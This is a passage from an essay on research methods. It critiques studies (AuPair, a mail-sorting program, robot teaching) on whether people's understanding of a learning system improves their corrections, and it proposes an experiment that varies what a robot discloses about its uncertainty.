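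Everyone received a 15-minute introduction to the controls. A randomly chosen 30 people also spent 15 minutes learning how the program worked, including how it judged two artists to be similar. All 62 then used AuPair at home over five days. Before and after, they answered six questions that each described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and offered four actions that might achieve it. The researchers scored their understanding as follows:

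score = sum over the six questions of (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) × confidence

Confidence ran from 1 to 4, depending on how many options the person could rule out. Someone with four right answers at confidence 3 and two wrong ones at confidence 2 would score 12 − 4 = 8, on a scale from −24 to 24.

The extra tutorial improved people's understanding. Those who had it scored higher immediately afterward (p = .004) and after five days (p < .001). Because the researchers assigned the tutorial at random, comparing the two groups is the cleanest test of whether better understanding leads to better results. The groups' satisfaction with the music did not differ significantly (p = .129), and a person's final understanding did not significantly predict their satisfaction (p = .272).

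The positive results concern how much each person's understanding changed over the five days:

| Improvement in understanding compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| How worthwhile the person found adjusting the program | R² = .07, p = .041 |
| Satisfaction with the music | R² = .06, p = .053 |
| Number of adjustments and checks, with the extra tutorial | r = .39, p = .031 |
| Number of adjustments and checks, without it | r = .01, p = .952 |
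| Time spent using the program | r = −.27, p = .032 |

An R² of .07 means improvement in understanding accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that people whose understanding improved could adjust the program more efficiently. But the count of adjustments and checks does not measure their quality, and it includes actions such as skipping to the next song or looking up a song's features.

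People may also have come to understand the program by adjusting it, which would reverse cause and effect. The researchers argue against this because they found no such correlation without the extra tutorial. But the tutorial might be what allowed people to learn from the program's responses. The two correlations also don't differ significantly in groups of this size (p ≈ .13 by a standard test), so it is risky to base an argument on the difference.

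Satisfaction was also an imperfect measure of teaching. The program had songs by about 5,300 artists, and some people were disappointed because it lacked the music they wanted. No adjustment could have fixed that.

### A mail program that explained its predictions

A later experiment had an objective measure of success. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) asked 77 people to train a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. The program started with five examples for each folder and 1,185 unsorted messages, and participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible.

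The program learned by counting how often each word appeared in the messages in each folder. Filing a message is therefore ambiguous in the same way as pushing a robot's arm. If someone files a message from Bob about hockey, the program may learn that "hockey" matters, that "Bob" does, or both. The 37 people in the control group could correct the program only by filing messages. The other 40 also saw which words led to each prediction, and could add words, remove them or change how much each one counted.

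After the session, participants explained how a similar program, trained on three short messages about swimming and tennis, would sort 12 new ones. The researchers graded these explanations out of 24 without knowing which group each participant was in. They measured the hockey and baseball program's accuracy by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a program finds most of the messages that belong in a folder and puts few wrong ones there.

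| Average | Filing only | Explanations and word controls |
|---|---|---|
| Messages filed | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 0 | 61 |
| Understanding (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Accuracy of the program people used | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy if the program considered every word | 0.94 | 0.87 |

People with the explanations understood the program better and trained it to be more accurate with fewer actions. Each action raised the F1 score by 0.0034 on average, compared with 0.0016 in the control group. But when the researchers recalculated the results with a program that used every word in the filed messages, the control group did better, because they had filed almost four times as many messages. So a group that understood the program less well could still produce a better one by giving it more examples.

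Across all 77 people, understanding correlated with accuracy at 0.28 (p = .013). Kulesza and colleagues say this confirms a link between the two. The correlation is weak evidence that understanding improved the corrections, because the groups differed on both measures. If explanations improve understanding and word controls improve accuracy, people who score high on one will tend to score high on the other, even if understanding has no effect on accuracy.

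The published test statistics show how large a correlation this would produce. They imply that, with all 77 people ranked on each measure, the explanation group stood about 25.0 places higher on average for understanding and 26.2 places higher for accuracy. If the two measures were unrelated within each group, the overall correlation would be:

0.25 × 25.0 × 26.2 / 494 = 0.33

Here 0.25 is the product of the two groups' shares of the participants, and 494 is the variance of the ranks from 1 to 77. The group differences are therefore enough to produce a correlation slightly larger than the published one. This assumes that the researchers used the accuracy of the program people worked with, which the paper does not state explicitly. If they did, the result is not evidence that people with better understanding trained better programs than others in their own group.

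The test of understanding also favoured the explanation group, because they had a sheet listing the important words for the swimming and tennis program while they answered it, and the control group did not. Most of the difference in scores came from questions about words with no obvious connection to the topic, where the explanation group averaged 6.8 out of 8 and the control group 2.8. The sheet would have been especially useful for these questions. The test also came after the task, so people who had trained their program well might have learned more about how it worked by doing so.

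Both experiments measured how well people understood a program's method, whereas a robot's teacher mainly needs to know what the robot has learned so far. A listener could know exactly how AuPair compares artists without realising that it has learned their taste incorrectly.

### Evidence from robots

More recent robot studies have the same gap. Merker and colleagues measured what the robot learned and how hard teachers found the teaching, but not what teachers believed about the robot. *What Do You Think I Think?* reported better teaching without greater confidence, but did not directly score whether teachers' beliefs about the learner were correct.

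People's confidence in their understanding is a poor measure of how accurate it is. In the AuPair study, people who did not get the extra tutorial initially rated their confidence at 4.5 out of 7. Five days later, they rated it at 5.25, about the same as the group that got the tutorial, although their test scores had not improved significantly.

Studies that did measure beliefs about a robot had mixed results. More accurate beliefs went with better teaching in the grid study by Gu and colleagues, but not in the scout game when the full explanation replaced the brief one. Even in the grid study, the sample runs could have improved teaching directly, by showing people where to demonstrate next.

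### Accurate beliefs as a sign of skill

Accurate beliefs and good corrections could be strongly correlated even if the beliefs don't improve the corrections. An attentive teacher, for example, is more likely to notice what the robot has learned and to guide its arm carefully.

Suppose 50 attentive teachers give an average of 0.45 bits of information per correction and 50 inattentive ones give 0.25, whatever they believe about the robot. Forty of the attentive teachers and 20 of the inattentive ones have accurate beliefs. The 60 teachers with accurate beliefs then average 0.38 bits, and the 40 with inaccurate beliefs average 0.30. This 0.08-bit difference comes entirely from attentiveness, though it could be mistaken for an effect of accurate beliefs.

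Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls this a common flaw in studies that try to explain an effect through an intermediate measure. Researchers can wrongly attribute to the measure the effects of anything correlated with it that they left out. Comparing each teacher with themselves removes constant differences in skill, but beliefs and corrections may both improve with practice. Researchers would therefore need to make teachers' beliefs both more and less accurate, in a random order.

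### An experiment that could separate the explanations

One way to do this is to vary the accuracy of what the robot discloses while keeping everything else about the lesson the same. Suppose the coffee-carrying arm has learned to keep the cup upright but has not learned about the laptop. Before each correction, the teacher gets one of these messages or none at all:

| Message | Mentions the laptop | Tells the teacher about this robot | Tells the teacher what to do |
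|---|---|---|---|
| "I am unsure about the laptop" | Yes | Yes, correctly | No |
| "I am unsure about the cup" | No | Yes, wrongly | No |
| "Another robot was unsure about the laptop" | Yes | No | No |
| "A random draw has picked the laptop for you to work on" | Yes | No | Yes |

If disclosure works only by directing attention, people should correct the laptop about as often after hearing about another robot as after hearing about their own. If it works as an instruction, the random draw should be at least as effective as the true report. Participants would need to know in advance that some reports may be wrong, and researchers should vary which feature the robot has not learned so that people cannot guess it.

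The robot should use the same update rule after every message, treat all features as equally reliable and start each test from the same weights. The researchers could score each correction by its information gain relative to the best available correction, and separately by how precisely the person moved the arm. Everyone should receive the same pay and give the same number of corrections, so that a motivated teacher cannot do better by giving more. Greater motivation might still make people's movements more precise, but it gives them no reason to switch from the cup to the laptop.

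Before each correction, teachers would also estimate how sure the robot is about each feature. If a teacher says 90 percent for the laptop and 60 percent for the cup, and the true figures are 50 and 95, the errors are 40 and 35 points, for an average of 37.5. Answering these questions may make teachers think harder about the robot, so half of them should teach without being asked. For that half, the researchers could count how often a teacher wrongly believes that the learner has understood, a measure that Callaghan and colleagues proposed in 2025.

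The analysis would then estimate how much of the message's effect on corrections occurs because the message changes the accuracy of the belief. The usual calculation multiplies the effect of the message on belief by the effect of belief on the correction. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) used this calculation to study how explanations written by a language model affected trust in another AI system. It attributed 0.239 of a total effect of 0.255 to people feeling that they understood the system better. The paper acknowledges that this does not establish the mechanism, because the researchers measured understanding but did not vary it independently.

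Researchers could address that problem by directly setting the beliefs of a second, randomly chosen set of teachers. For example, some could watch the robot's current behaviour until they could predict it, while others watched recordings from before its last few lessons. Imai calls this a parallel design. It works only if setting teachers' beliefs affects their corrections only through those beliefs, but watching the robot might also teach people how to move the arm. The precision scores would help to detect that.

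The false reports also test whether beliefs themselves affect corrections. If teachers choose corrections by their expected effect, careful teachers who believe the false report that the robot has trouble with the cup should give the robot less information than teachers who choose at random. If skill alone explained the link between beliefs and corrections, careful teachers would do better after every message. Attention could also make careful teachers do worse, since the false report mentions the cup, but the effect should then be just as strong when the report is about another robot.
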